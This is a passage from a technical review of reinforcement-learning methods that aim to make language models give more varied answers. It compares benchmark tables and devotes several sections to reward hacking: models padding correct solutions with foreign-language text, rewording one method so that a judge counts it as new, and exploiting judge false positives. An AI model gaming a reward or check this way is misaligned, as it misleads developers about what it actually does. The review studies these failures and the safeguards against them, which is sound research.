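| Creative priming, with deviation reward | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

DARLING had the highest quality, but its 20.5 distinct answers are not clearly more than the original model's 18.1, since each figure has a 95% margin of error of more than three. Embedding distance didn't increase either. The filtered count was bound to be low, because DARLING's reward doesn't favour answers that differ from the original model's. When Albalak and colleagues added a reward for such answers, DARLING matched creative priming trained without one.

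This result is weaker evidence against DARLING than it looks. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the 8B model trained with DARLING also gave about as many distinct answers after training as before, but it avoided the steep fall seen under GRPO. Albalak and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a model trained for quality alone, so it can't show whether DARLING prevented a similar fall here. Raising quality while keeping variety roughly constant is close to what the method is meant to do.

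Two details may also have put DARLING at a disadvantage. Albalak and colleagues give one advantage formula for all their methods, and it divides by the standard deviation. If they used it for DARLING, Li and colleagues' own ablation suggests that the run lost a lot of variety. Albalak and colleagues also multiplied the diversity score by the raw output of a different reward model. They set the quality threshold for the other methods at −5, which suggests that acceptable responses can have negative rewards. When the reward is negative, DARLING's product favours common responses over rare ones. They otherwise kept DARLING's original training settings, and they gave it ten passes over the data, compared with two for the other methods.

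DARLING also moved furthest from the original model's style, judging by its use of function words such as "the" and "of". When asked what a time traveller notices first, the original model wrote a descriptive paragraph, while DARLING's response turned into a numbered analysis with percentages. Albalak and colleagues found that DARLING's responses were long and heavily formatted across prompts, which fits the long explanations in the Llama examples.

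The evidence for the paradox comes from DGRPO with the deviation reward. When Albalak and colleagues increased the group size from 8 to 64, its responses moved further from the original model's, but quality fell from 77.3 to 69.1 and distinct answers fell from 33.4 to 24.5. This shows that larger groups don't fix the deviation reward. It is weaker evidence about DARLING, which they did not test with larger groups.

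*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, a method that trains one model to answer under several numbered roles. MoDA rewards each response for its embedding distance from the nearest response under another role, but only if the response passes a quality threshold. Separate penalties discourage gaming the reward. The comparison includes two versions of DARLING, one trained on WildChat prompts, as in the original recipe, and the other on MoDA's mixture of instruction-following and open-ended prompts.

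The table gives results with the model's extended reasoning turned off. In the PreScience test, the model proposes a title and abstract for a future scientific paper. General ability is average accuracy on seven standard tests, including tests of school mathematics and factual questions.

| Method | NoveltyBench: distance | NoveltyBench: quality | PreScience: distance | PreScience: quality | General ability |
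|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.224 | 4.58 | 0.155 | 4.25 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, WildChat | 0.335 | 4.00 | 0.192 | 4.03 | 62.7% |
| DARLING, mixture | 0.281 | 5.24 | 0.541 | 2.33 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.380 | 4.87 | 0.233 | 3.96 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.470 | 5.47 | 0.176 | 3.96 | 73.2% |

The NoveltyBench answers from both DARLING models were further apart in embedding distance than the original model's. This is some evidence of added variety that does not rely on NoveltyBench's labels, but changes in style can also increase embedding distance. A second measure, which uses a classifier trained on entailment labels, hardly changed. The original model scored 0.493 on NoveltyBench, and the two DARLING models scored 0.480 and 0.513.

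The mixture version had the highest diversity on PreScience, but its quality fell by almost half. Across the other three diversity tests, the average distance was about 0.24 for both versions, 0.17 for the original model, and 0.50 for MoDA.

DARLING also seems to have weakened some abilities outside open-ended writing. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell from 84.5% to 77.9% for the WildChat version and to 63.5% for the mixture version. Gains on other tests, such as one for common misconceptions, offset much of this loss in the average score. Li and colleagues' open-ended models may have had the same problem, as DARLING scored slightly below GRPO on Arena-Hard's difficult mathematics and coding prompts.

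The comparison favours MoDA in two respects. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that every method received the numbered roles during the diversity tests, although only MoDA had trained with them. MoDA's reward is also an embedding distance, so the evaluation's distance measure is close to what MoDA learned to maximise. The shared-labels problem in DARLING's own evaluation is similar, but it favours DARLING.

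Creative priming and MoDA may lead because they give the model a different text to respond to each time, while DARLING has to produce all its variety from one unchanged prompt. Varying the prompt is not enough without training, however. An untrained Qwen3-8B writing the primers raised the number of distinct answers only from 18.1 to 20.0, and MoDA's embedding distances were 77% higher than those from role prompts without training. The trained primer model also worked with models that were not used in its training. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, it raised the number of distinct answers from 2.8 to 28.5 out of 64, though priming adds a generation step to each response.

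### What human readers counted as variety

Models gave all the scores reported so far. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, asked people to rate sets of stories, but they did not include DARLING in the comparison. Their method, DivLM, first trains a model on novels and stories. It then applies GRPO with a judge that labels each story's genre, style and tone and lists its named characters and places. A story that meets a quality threshold receives a higher reward if its labels help balance those in its group and its names appear in few of the other stories.

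Three people read five stories for each of 30 prompts and scored each set from 1 to 5 for quality and for diversity. The comparison included DQO, which rewards widely spread embeddings, and DDPO, which trains on preference pairs with extra weight on diversity. The last column comes from a separate automatic test with 100 prompts.

| Method, on Llama-3.1-8B | Human rating: quality | Human rating: diversity | Embedding distance |
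|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 | 0.135 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 | 0.236 |
| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 | 0.226 |

DDPO was the most varied method by embedding distance, but the human raters judged it far less diverse than DivLM and barely more diverse than DQO. Fewer than 2% of DDPO's stories were complete in the automatic test, and Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people are reluctant to call a set of poor stories diverse. Embedding distances therefore may not reliably predict how diverse readers would find the outputs of DARLING, MoDA or creative priming, especially where quality differs as much as it did on PreScience.

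The ratings also raise a question about NoveltyBench's rule that two stories with the same plot and different character names are equivalent. DivLM, by contrast, rewards the model for changing the names. But DivLM also changed genre, style and tone, so the ratings can't show whether new names alone would have made the stories seem more varied to readers.

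## Earning the bonus without finding a new method

A model earns a diversity bonus when the judge labels its solution as different from the rest of the group, whether or not the solution uses a new method. Judges sometimes mistakenly label two write-ups of the same method as different. If the model can produce such write-ups more easily than it can find a new method, training should make them more common. The bonus would then rise while the number of methods stayed the same or fell.

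The reward depends on the judge's verdict by design, and even GPT-5.2 disagreed with human labels on 15% of pairs. The further claim that training amplifies the mistakes that increase the reward needs evidence.

Suppose all eight rollouts solve a quadratic equation correctly with the formula, and one of them ends by substituting the roots back into the equation. The judge should ignore this check, but it puts the rollout in its own cluster. There would be no learning signal from this group under ordinary GRPO because every reward is equal. With a bonus for rare correct solutions, the rewards differ only because of the judge's mistake.

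If the training program divides by the standard deviation, the rollout with the check gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. Shrinking the bonus doesn't change these numbers, because its coefficient cancels in the division. By comparison, a right answer in a group with six right and two wrong gets 0.58 under GRPO. One such mistake does little harm, but if the judge regularly treats a final check as a different method, the model will learn to add a check to some of its solutions.

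### Rewards for surface differences

The most obvious cases come from rewards that measure wording directly. Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's mathematics classifier with the share of a solution's 4-grams that appear in no other solution in the group. The model often raised this score by writing text in another language or by reflecting on the problem's difficulty.

Such padding raises the reward for a correct solution, even though DARLING gives wrong answers no reward. If a correct solution contains 300 4-grams, 120 of them unique to it, its score is 0.40. Adding 100 unique 4-grams of commentary raises the score to 220/400, or 0.55, and the reward by more than a third.

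The padding did not improve results on mathematics problems. Average pass@1 fell from 23.40% with GRPO to 22.49%. Average pass@128 rose slightly, from 53.42% to 54.46%, but the rise came from two contests with 30 problems each. On the 675 problems of OlympiadBench, pass@128 fell from 70.37% to 67.47%. If every problem counted equally, overall pass@128 would fall by about 2.3 points.

In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem with DQO, which rewards a group of responses for having widely spread embeddings. When the quality reward depended only on the final answer, the model added irrelevant text after a correct answer. They replaced that reward with a reward model for mathematics.

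A model can also score well with very few distinct answers. In one experiment, a model was asked to recommend a city to visit, and one version was trained to increase the average embedding distance between pairs of responses. Two cities dominated its recommendations, because two widely separated clusters are enough to make the average distance large. Training with DQO's usual score, which measures the volume that the embeddings span, produced a wider range of cities.

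DIVER shows a less obvious failure. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), which introduced it, acknowledges that a diversity reward is much easier to earn than a correctness reward on hard problems. DIVER therefore caps its bonus and gives it only to correct solutions. Lee and colleagues tested two versions of the bonus. One rewards a solution for sharing few word sequences with the other solutions, and the second rewards it for containing equations that they lack.

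They measured strategy coverage on 150 problems from MATH, using 64 samples per problem. If $M$ of the samples are correct and the judge sorts them into clusters of sizes $n_1, \dots, n_k$, the estimate for 16 correct samples is

$$\text{cov@}16 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(1 - \frac{\binom{M-n_i}{16}}{\binom{M}{16}}\right)$$

Each term is the chance that a random selection of 16 correct solutions includes at least one from a given cluster. If all 64 samples are correct and the clusters contain 60, 3 and 1 of them, coverage is $1 + 0.58 + 0.25 = 1.83$. A model can therefore score about 1.8 while using one method almost every time.

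| Training | 3B: pass@32 | 3B: coverage | 7B: pass@32 | 7B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen2.5) | 60.3% | 2.30 | 66.5% | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 64.4% | 1.79 | 71.7% | 1.76 |
| DQO | 63.9% | 1.85 | 66.2% | 1.51 |
| DIVER, wording | 65.9% | 1.52 | 72.2% | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 66.7% | 1.88 | 71.1% | 1.57 |

Both versions of DIVER maintained the measure they rewarded, but neither preserved the original model's strategies. With the 7B model, DQO and both versions of DIVER ended up below GRPO, though that ranking is uncertain because it rests on one run per method. Over three runs with the 3B model, the differences from GRPO were within the usual variation, but every method's drop from the original model was much larger than that variation. Training for 200 steps instead of 100 made the drop larger, leaving the 3B model's coverage at 1.45 with both GRPO and the wording version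 of DIVER, and at 1.59 with DQO.

To find out what DIVER had varied instead, Lee and colleagues split the increase in textual diversity between steps 25 and 100 into three parts. If $a$ is the share of solution pairs that use the same strategy, and $\mu_{\text{same}}$ and $\mu_{\text{diff}}$ are the average textual distances within and between strategies, then

$$\Delta \text{TD} = \bar{a}\,\Delta\mu_{\text{same}} + (1-\bar{a})\,\Delta\mu_{\text{diff}} + \Delta a\,(\bar{\mu}_{\text{same}} - \bar{\mu}_{\text{diff}})$$

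where a bar denotes the average of the two checkpoints. The first term, greater textual distance between solutions with the same strategy, accounted for 80.6% of the gain. A move toward more strategies would show up in the last term, which can't have contributed much unless distances between strategies shrank.

The 80.6% doesn't show that DIVER changed the wording of same-strategy solutions more than the wording of different-strategy ones. If 80% of pairs shared a strategy and every distance grew equally, the first term would still account for 80% of the gain. In the example with clusters of 60, 3 and 1, 88% of pairs share a strategy. The result for equations is more informative because it compares separate sets of four solutions. Equation diversity rose sharply in sets with one strategy and changed little in sets split evenly between two strategies.

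Some evidence also indicates that rewording earns less than this suggests. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), a language model polished the wording and notation of 300 solutions to AIME problems while keeping every reasoning step. The rewritten solutions had an average cosine similarity of 0.834 to their originals, compared with 0.681 between separate solutions to the same problem. The paper concludes that its novelty score reflects reasoning rather than surface form.

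That conclusion seems too strong for a score that a model is trained to increase. Rewriting a solution moved it a distance of 0.166, about half the 0.319 between two independent solutions. A model that had been repeating itself could therefore raise its score a lot by rewording, even if a new method would raise it more. The test was also easier than Lee and colleagues' paraphrase test, because it compared each rewrite with its own original instead of with another solution that used the same strategy.

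### Rewarding a judge's count of strategies

Rewording should be less likely to earn a bonus from a judge of strategy, since the judge is instructed to ignore wording. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing DIVER's bonus with one based on a judge's clusters. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH training set for 100 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. The judge used during training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, clustered only the correct rollouts. The held-out judge was GPT-5.2, with the same clustering prompt.

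They tried three formulas for the bonus for a correct solution in a cluster of size $n$: $1/\sqrt{n}$, a smoothed version $\sqrt{3/(n+2)}$, and $1/n$. The table shows what each solution would earn if all eight rollouts were correct.

| The judge's clusters | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Smoothed | $1/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster of eight | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Two clusters of four | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
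| Eight clusters of one | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With any of these formulas, a model can increase its bonus by using more strategies, or by writing up one strategy in ways that the judge classifies as different. The accuracy results below are from OlympiadBench, and the coverage results are from the 150 MATH problems.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Coverage, held-out judge | Coverage, in-loop judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
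| None | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Judge bonus, $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 29.7% | 65.0% | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Judge bonus, smoothed | 29.4% | 64.3% | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| Judge bonus, $1/n$ | 29.5% | 66.2% | 1.49 | 1.71 |

According to the held-out judge, all three models used fewer strategies than the GRPO model, which had no diversity reward. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Over three GRPO runs, coverage averaged 1.71 with a standard deviation of 0.09, and the judge-bonus models scored two to three standard deviations below that average.

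Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned the in-loop judge's preferences instead of broadening its strategies. They point out that the held-out judge gave higher counts than the in-loop judge for the original and GRPO models, but lower counts for all three models trained with the bonus. With the $1/\sqrt{n}$ formula, the order reversed within the first few steps. By the end, coverage had dropped 18% as measured by the in-loop judge and 38% as measured by the held-out one.

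Some of this divergence also occurs without a bonus. Under GRPO, the in-loop count fell 16% and the held-out count fell 22%. The extra divergence under the judge bonus suggests that the model was exploiting the judge.

However, the in-loop count barely differed from GRPO's, with three scores of 1.66, 1.79 and 1.71 against 1.70 for GRPO. When a model exploits a reward, the rewarded measure would normally rise well above its level without the reward. A bonus too weak to stop the narrowing could produce similar in-loop scores, but it would not explain why the held-out counts fell below GRPO's, unless GPT-5.2 undercounts strategies in the solutions these models write.

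The comparison with Claude Sonnet 5 shows that this could happen. GPT-5.2's count was 0.17 higher than Claude's for the original model but 0.24 lower for the wording version of DIVER, a swing of 0.41, even though that version was trained against neither judge. The swings that Lee and colleagues attribute to exploitation were only somewhat larger, at 0.49 to 0.56. They report no Claude scores for the models trained with the judge bonus, and no human labels for those models' solutions.

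The safest conclusion is that this reward failed to preserve strategies, since both judges counted fewer strategies after training than before. The model probably also learned to exploit the in-loop judge, though this is less certain. Examples of solutions that only one judge treated as different would help settle this, especially if people labelled them.

Here again, pass@k did not track the number of strategies. All three models beat the GRPO run at pass@1, and two beat it at pass@32, but the held-out judge counted fewer strategies for all three. The gains are small, and only the $1/n$ version also beats the three-run GRPO average of 65.1% at pass@32. Still, pass@32 did not drop clearly, as it should have if it depended on the number of strategies. Accuracy and coverage came from different problems, however, so the models might have kept more strategies on OlympiadBench than on MATH.

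### Which mistakes training amplifies

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied a related kind of judge, one that decides whether an answer is correct. Such judges sometimes accept a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. They wanted to predict which of these flaws a model would exploit during GRPO training. Their prediction multiplies how often the model produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. They call the product the pattern's *exposure*:

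$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of rollouts per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of them that contain the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of wrongly rewarded rollouts per step.

In 12 of the main experiment's 36 runs, the model exploited a flaw in the judge. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. The model exploited a 97.9% accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems, but a 93.3% accurate judge in only one of three.

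The judges in these experiments assessed correctness, and the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the numbers don't carry over to diversity rewards, though the mechanism probably does. An equivalence judge could agree with people on most pairs and still be easy to exploit if it misjudges something the model already writes often.

Diversity judges may be more vulnerable than correctness judges in one respect. The patterns that could fool a correctness judge appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses before any special preparation, so Lyu and colleagues had to add examples to the fine-tuning data before the model exploited them. But models already vary their notation, level of detail and final checks from one sample to the next. If 5% of 1,024 rollouts contained a feature that led a diversity judge to start a false cluster a fifth of the time, a training step would include about ten wrongly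 rewarded rollouts.

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward. When a bonus goes only to correct solutions, the groups most vulnerable to exploitation are probably those in which every answer is correct. All the answers then earn the same reward for correctness, as in the example of the added check, so the judge's verdict alone determines the update.

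A rarity bonus limits how much any single trick can earn. If half the rollouts end with a check, the judge sorts them into two clusters of four, and adding checks to more rollouts would make that cluster more common and reduce its bonus. To earn more, the model has to find other differences that the judge mistakes for different strategies. The result could be a mix of small stylistic variations, which would be harder to notice than a sudden switch to another language. *Forty Shades of Blue* warns that verbose or superficially different responses can exploit a reward for diversity alone.

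### Why Poly-EPO's counts went up

Orney and colleagues saw the number of strategies rise during training with Poly-EPO, which seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' result, but they measured it only with the in-loop judge.

Orney and colleagues deny diversity credit to responses that give an answer without any steps or contain unintelligible text, because they had seen models exploit the reward in these cruder ways. That rule would not catch a coherent solution that merely presents a familiar method differently. They acknowledge in their conclusion that their method may be open to reward hacking.

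Part of the rise could also come from greater accuracy, because their count, unlike strategy coverage, isn't taken over a fixed number of correct solutions. But accuracy can't explain all of it, because the count fell under GRPO, which also trains for accuracy.

The two experiments differ in many ways besides the choice of judge for the final count:

| | Lee and colleagues' judge bonus | Poly-EPO |
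|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Training problems | MATH training set | Polaris-53k |
| Training steps | 100 | 850 |
| In-loop judge | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
| Rollouts the judge reads | Correct ones | All eight |
| Rule for sameness | Merge when in doubt | Plan and technique must both match at every key step |
| Reward | Bonus added for each correct solution | Accuracy times diversity for each set of four |
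| Judge that counts strategies | Both in-loop and held-out | In-loop |
| Solutions compared | 16 correct ones per problem | Correct ones in each training group |

Using a held-out judge can't explain the whole conflict, because the results differ even by the in-loop counts. The in-loop count fell from 2.03 to between 1.66 and 1.79 in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but it rose in Poly-EPO's. A difference in the model, the reward or the rule for what counts as the same must also matter.

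One likely reason is that Poly-EPO has a stricter rule for calling two solutions the same. The rule counts more real differences, but also more minor ones that the model can easily produce. Even if the in-loop judge applied its instructions perfectly, a rising count of distinct solutions could include many that GPT-5.2 would group together under Lee and colleagues' prompt.

The form of the reward also seems to matter, because the count stayed roughly flat under GRPO+DIV, which used the same judge. This result is hard to interpret, since Lee and colleagues found that the in-loop judge's count can stay fairly stable while another judge's count falls steeply.

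The polynomial task is better evidence for Poly-EPO because it needed no judge. It shows that the set-based reward can raise the count it optimises. When the count comes from a judge, the same reward would encourage both new strategies and old ones that the judge mistakes for new.

Nobody has used a held-out judge to count the strategies in the solutions from DARLING's mathematics models either. DARLING's classifier learned from Llama's labels, so the language model could exploit any mistakes that the classifier copied from Llama. The evidence for Uniqueness-Aware RL is somewhat better because Hu and colleagues compared its output with human solutions, although greater accuracy could also have raised its score in that comparison.

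Lee and colleagues' negative result comes from one 3-billion-parameter model, and they say larger models need testing. Scoring saved Poly-EPO checkpoints with a held-out judge, on equal numbers of correct solutions, would be a direct way to investigate the conflict and would take little compute.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Even a perfect judge of strategy could reward flawed reasoning. Suppose a rollout rewrites $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$ as $x(x-5) = -6$, factors $-6$ as $2 \times (-3)$ and $3 \times (-2)$, and concludes that $x$ is 2 or 3. The answer is right, but the reasoning assumes that both factors are integers, which they need not be. The same reasoning finds no roots of $x^2 - 5x + 5 = 0$, which has two real roots.

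A judge would correctly classify this solution as different from the quadratic formula. If five other rollouts used the formula correctly and two failed, Hu and colleagues' weighting would give the flawed solution an advantage of 0.58 and each of the five sound ones 0.12. The automatic check tests only the final answer, so a flawed method that reaches the right answer by luck also passes.

Training would eventually penalise this method on problems where it gives wrong answers. But a bonus for rare correct solutions lowers the success rate an unusual method needs before training reinforces it, whether or not its reasoning is sound. A flawed method could therefore persist if it happens to give the right answer often enough.

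In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied how often unusual correct solutions are flawed. They sampled 32 solutions to each Minerva problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. They scored each correct solution by its average similarity to the other correct ones, giving equal weight to embedding similarity and word overlap. For each of 126 problems, annotators then compared the most typical correct solution with the least typical one, without knowing which was which.

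They called a solution *spurious* if it contained an unresolved error or did not adequately support its answer. Of the least typical solutions, 35% were spurious, compared with 22% of the most typical. Solutions that were sound throughout made up 31% of the least typical and 47% of the most typical, and the rest corrected their own errors. The largest difference was in internal contradictions, which were 21 percentage points more common in the least typical solutions.

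Unusual solutions were more likely to be flawed, but about two-thirds of them reached a sound conclusion. More than a fifth of the typical solutions were spurious, so agreement among rollouts doesn't guarantee a sound solution. Son and colleagues point out that several rollouts can share the same mistake.

These figures are hard to apply to a strategy judge because the similarity score doesn't identify strategies. A solution that contradicts itself and changes direction will differ from the others in wording even if it follows the usual plan, but a good strategy judge should still put it in the common cluster. A solution that misuses a condition or makes an unjustified leap is more likely to earn an undeserved bonus, because a judge could reasonably treat the error as a different method.

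Son and colleagues also audited 100 problems that four trained models had all answered correctly. GRPO's solutions were spurious on 32% of them, DRA-GRPO's on 37%, and RoAR's on 18%. DRA-GRPO gives more weight to responses that are less similar to the rest of the group, while RoAR, their own method, rewards correct solutions for agreeing with the group.

The 19-point gap between DRA-GRPO and RoAR is unlikely to be due to chance, but it mostly reflects RoAR's improvement over GRPO. DRA-GRPO produced only five more spurious solutions than GRPO, too few to show that rewarding diversity made the reasoning worse. Son and colleagues also used a released DRA-GRPO checkpoint instead of training their own, so differences in training could account for the gap. DRA-GRPO uses no equivalence judge, and the audit did not include DARLING, Uniqueness-Aware RL or Poly-EPO.

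## Safeguards, and ways to keep the judge out of training

As a safeguard, several of the methods described so far give the diversity bonus only to correct responses, so a model can't get it for nonsense. The model can still get the bonus by rewording a correct solution if the judge counts the rewording as different. Preventing this requires a better judge or a reward that doesn't depend on a judge.

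### Gates and penalties

Open-ended requests have no correct answers, so a quality threshold has to take the place of the correctness check. The MoDA method in *Forty Shades of Blue* sets a separate threshold for each prompt. Before training, the original model writes five responses and a reward model scores them. The threshold is

$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s})$$

where $s_{\min}$, $\bar{s}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest, mean and highest of the five scores, and $\alpha$ is a constant. If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. A response that scores 3 gets no credit for being different. A response that scores 4 does, although it is worse than the original model's average.

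MoDA also subtracts penalties for excessive length, for answering in the wrong language, and for bad formatting or mentioning the numbered role in the prompt. These penalties target specific tricks. Li and colleagues' model, for example, had padded its solutions with text in another language.

The ablations support using the gate. A version trained for diversity alone gave the most varied responses, but its accuracy on general tests collapsed when it answered under the numbered roles. When the reward was a weighted sum of quality and diversity, a weight of 1 added little variety, while weights of 10 and 100 added much more but reduced accuracy under the roles. Without the language penalty, quality dropped in some cases because the model mixed languages.

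The gate still lets some weak answers through. With extended reasoning turned on, MoDA tripled the embedding distance on NoveltyBench, but the benchmark's quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. One prompt asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. MoDA's six answers included *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. These are different books, but *The Night Fire*, a Michael Connelly thriller, is a doubtful answer.

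*All Roads Lead to Rome* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2026) adds a second precaution for models that answer questions about images. It gives the bonus only to correct responses and lowers the bonus's weight from 0.4 to 0.1 during training, so that the model explores early and settles later. The paper's advantage formula partly undoes any limit the falling weight places on exploitation. The formula sorts 15 responses into three clusters by embedding distance and divides by the standard deviation within each cluster. In a cluster of correct, well-formatted responses, the weight cancels, so the advantages are the same at 0.1 as at 0.4.

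### Making the judge harder to fool

Developers could try to catch reworded solutions by using several judges, changing judges during training, or retraining the judge on its mistakes. No published study seems to have tested these ideas in a diversity reward, so the case for them rests on reasoning and indirect evidence.

With two judges, the program could give the bonus only when both label a solution different. Suppose each judge wrongly labels 10% of pairs that share a strategy as different. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel only 1% of these pairs, but if they make the same mistakes, both will mislabel 10%. Requiring agreement also means missing more real differences. If each judge independently misses 10% of them, 19% will go without a bonus.

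Lee and colleagues' test of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 is mildly encouraging here. Each judge got 12 of the 80 human-labelled pairs wrong, but the errors fell on different kinds of pair, so the judges shared at most seven. However, neither judge was part of a reward during the test, and a model in training could still find the mistakes they share.

Rotating judges would probably slow exploitation without stopping it. With three judges in rotation, a trick that fooled only one of them would earn a bonus in about a third of the training steps. It would usually not be penalized in the other steps, so on average training would still make it more common.

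Training on adversarial paraphrases could make a classifier such as DARLING's harder to fool with rewording. A language model would rewrite a solution without changing its method, and developers would add the pair to the classifier's training data with the label "same". Lee and colleagues produced such paraphrases, but they used them to test text distances, not to train a judge. The data would also need pairs that look alike but use different methods, since otherwise the classifier could learn to label almost everything "same". The model in training might still find a kind of rewording that the paraphrases didn't cover, so developers would have to keep adding new examples.

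A more practical precaution is to check the model regularly with a held-out judge. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with the $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus, the two judges' counts changed order within the first few steps, so an early check could have revealed the problem. At their price of about $7 per model, auditing every tenth step of a 100-step run would cost about $70. If developers used those counts to choose a checkpoint, they would start to select for the held-out judge's mistakes as well. The final count should therefore come from another judge or from people.

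### Declaring a strategy and checking it

*LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* avoids a language-model judge by giving the model a fixed list of strategies. Its method, Strategy-Diverse Reinforcement Learning (SDRL), trains a model to write programs for optimisation problems such as planning a delivery route. Each response must begin with one of three tags:

- *Solver-integrated reasoning*: the program states the problem as equations and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver.
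- *Exact combinatorial algorithm*: the program finds the best answer itself, for example by dynamic programming.
- *Heuristic search*: the program looks for a good answer without a guarantee that it is the best, for example by simulated annealing.

A bonus for rare tags would be easy to exploit, because the model could write "heuristic search" above a program that calls Gurobi. Simple rules compare the tag with the response. The solver tag requires at least one solver call in the code, and mentioning a solver in the explanation doesn't count. The heuristic tag requires a sign of a heuristic method and no solver call. The exact-algorithm tag requires no solver call and at least as many signs of exact methods as of heuristic ones. A response that fails the check keeps its reward for correctness but gets no diversity bonus. The strategy counts also exclude it, so its tag can't change the bonus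 for other responses.

The bonus for a correct response has two levels:

$$R_{\text{div}} = 0.7\left(-\frac{\log p}{\log N}\right) + 0.3\,R_{\text{runtime}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of correct responses that passed the check, and $p$ is the share of them with the same tag as the response being scored. Suppose all 16 responses in a group qualify, with 12 using the solver, three an exact algorithm and one a heuristic. The first term gives each solver response 0.07, each exact-algorithm response 0.42 and the heuristic response 0.70.

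The second term rewards variety within a strategy, measured by running time. If nine of the 12 solver programs take about 0.1 seconds and three take about 1 second, the term adds 0.05 to each of the nine and 0.23 to each of the three. This could encourage the model to write deliberately slow programs, so the researchers re-ran the programs written before and after training. On the benchmark with the longest running times, the slowest tenth of correct programs took at least 150 seconds before training and at least 85 seconds after. Median times rose slightly on every benchmark, but the researchers found no sign of widespread stalling. The check doesn't show that programs with different running times use different methods.

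The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each part of the bonus separately. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Diversity bonus | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 58.5% |
| Running time only | 44.4% | 59.0% |
| Strategy only | 44.0% | 61.5% |
| Both | 45.6% | 62.3% |

The strategy term seems to account for most of the gain in pass@8. In six runs with different weights on that term, pass@8 was between 60.9% and 62.3%, higher than in either version without it. Solver programs dominated at first, but heuristic search became steadily more common during training. None of the experiments removed the tag check, so they don't show how often the model would have used false tags without it.

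The rules can misclassify a program because they accept signs of an exact or heuristic method from its explanation as well as its code. For example, a program that tries every possible route might pass as heuristic search if its explanation mentioned "local search".

Still, a fixed list prevents the main form of exploitation, because a model can't create a fourth strategy by rewording its answer. This works for optimisation because three broad strategies cover most programs and calls to a solver are easy to spot in the code. Competition mathematics has no such list. Tags based on the six solutions to the triangle problem that Lee and colleagues show would not cover the shorter solution by Pythagoras' theorem. Adding an "other" tag would require a person or a model to decide which solutions with that tag were really new.

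### Measuring what an agent does

When a model acts in an environment, a program can record the model's actions and ignore how the model describes them. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a method called TJPO. The user chooses a *trajectory descriptor*, a list of numbers that summarises one attempt at a task. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, one descriptor records which locations the agent visits and another records the mix of action types. An agent can't raise its diversity score under either descriptor just by rewording its reasoning.

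For each attempt, the program averages the distance between its descriptor $\mathbf{z}_i$ and those of the other attempts in the group:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(\mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{z}_j)$$

TJPO standardises the diversity scores within the group, multiplies them by a weight $\lambda$, and adds them to the ordinary advantage. Because it standardises them separately from the reward, $\lambda$ doesn't cancel. If all eight attempts succeed and one takes a different route, that attempt gets $0.3 \times 2.65 = 0.79$ at $\lambda = 0.3$, instead of the 2.65 it would get if the bonus were part of the reward in GRPO. TJPO has no correctness gate, so failed attempts can earn this credit too.

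With the location descriptor, the average distance between successful attempts rose from 0.086 to 0.132, while the success rate fell from 91.6% to 90.5%. The action descriptor lowered the success rate further, to 86.8%. Each descriptor also increased variety as measured by the other. This is a useful check, similar to scoring with a held-out judge, although visiting different places usually also changes the mix of actions.

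An agent could exploit the location descriptor by wandering into unnecessary rooms. Successful attempts became slightly longer at $\lambda = 0.3$, rising from 9.2 to 9.7 steps, but took only 8.1 steps at $\lambda = 0.5$, so detours don't seem to explain the result.

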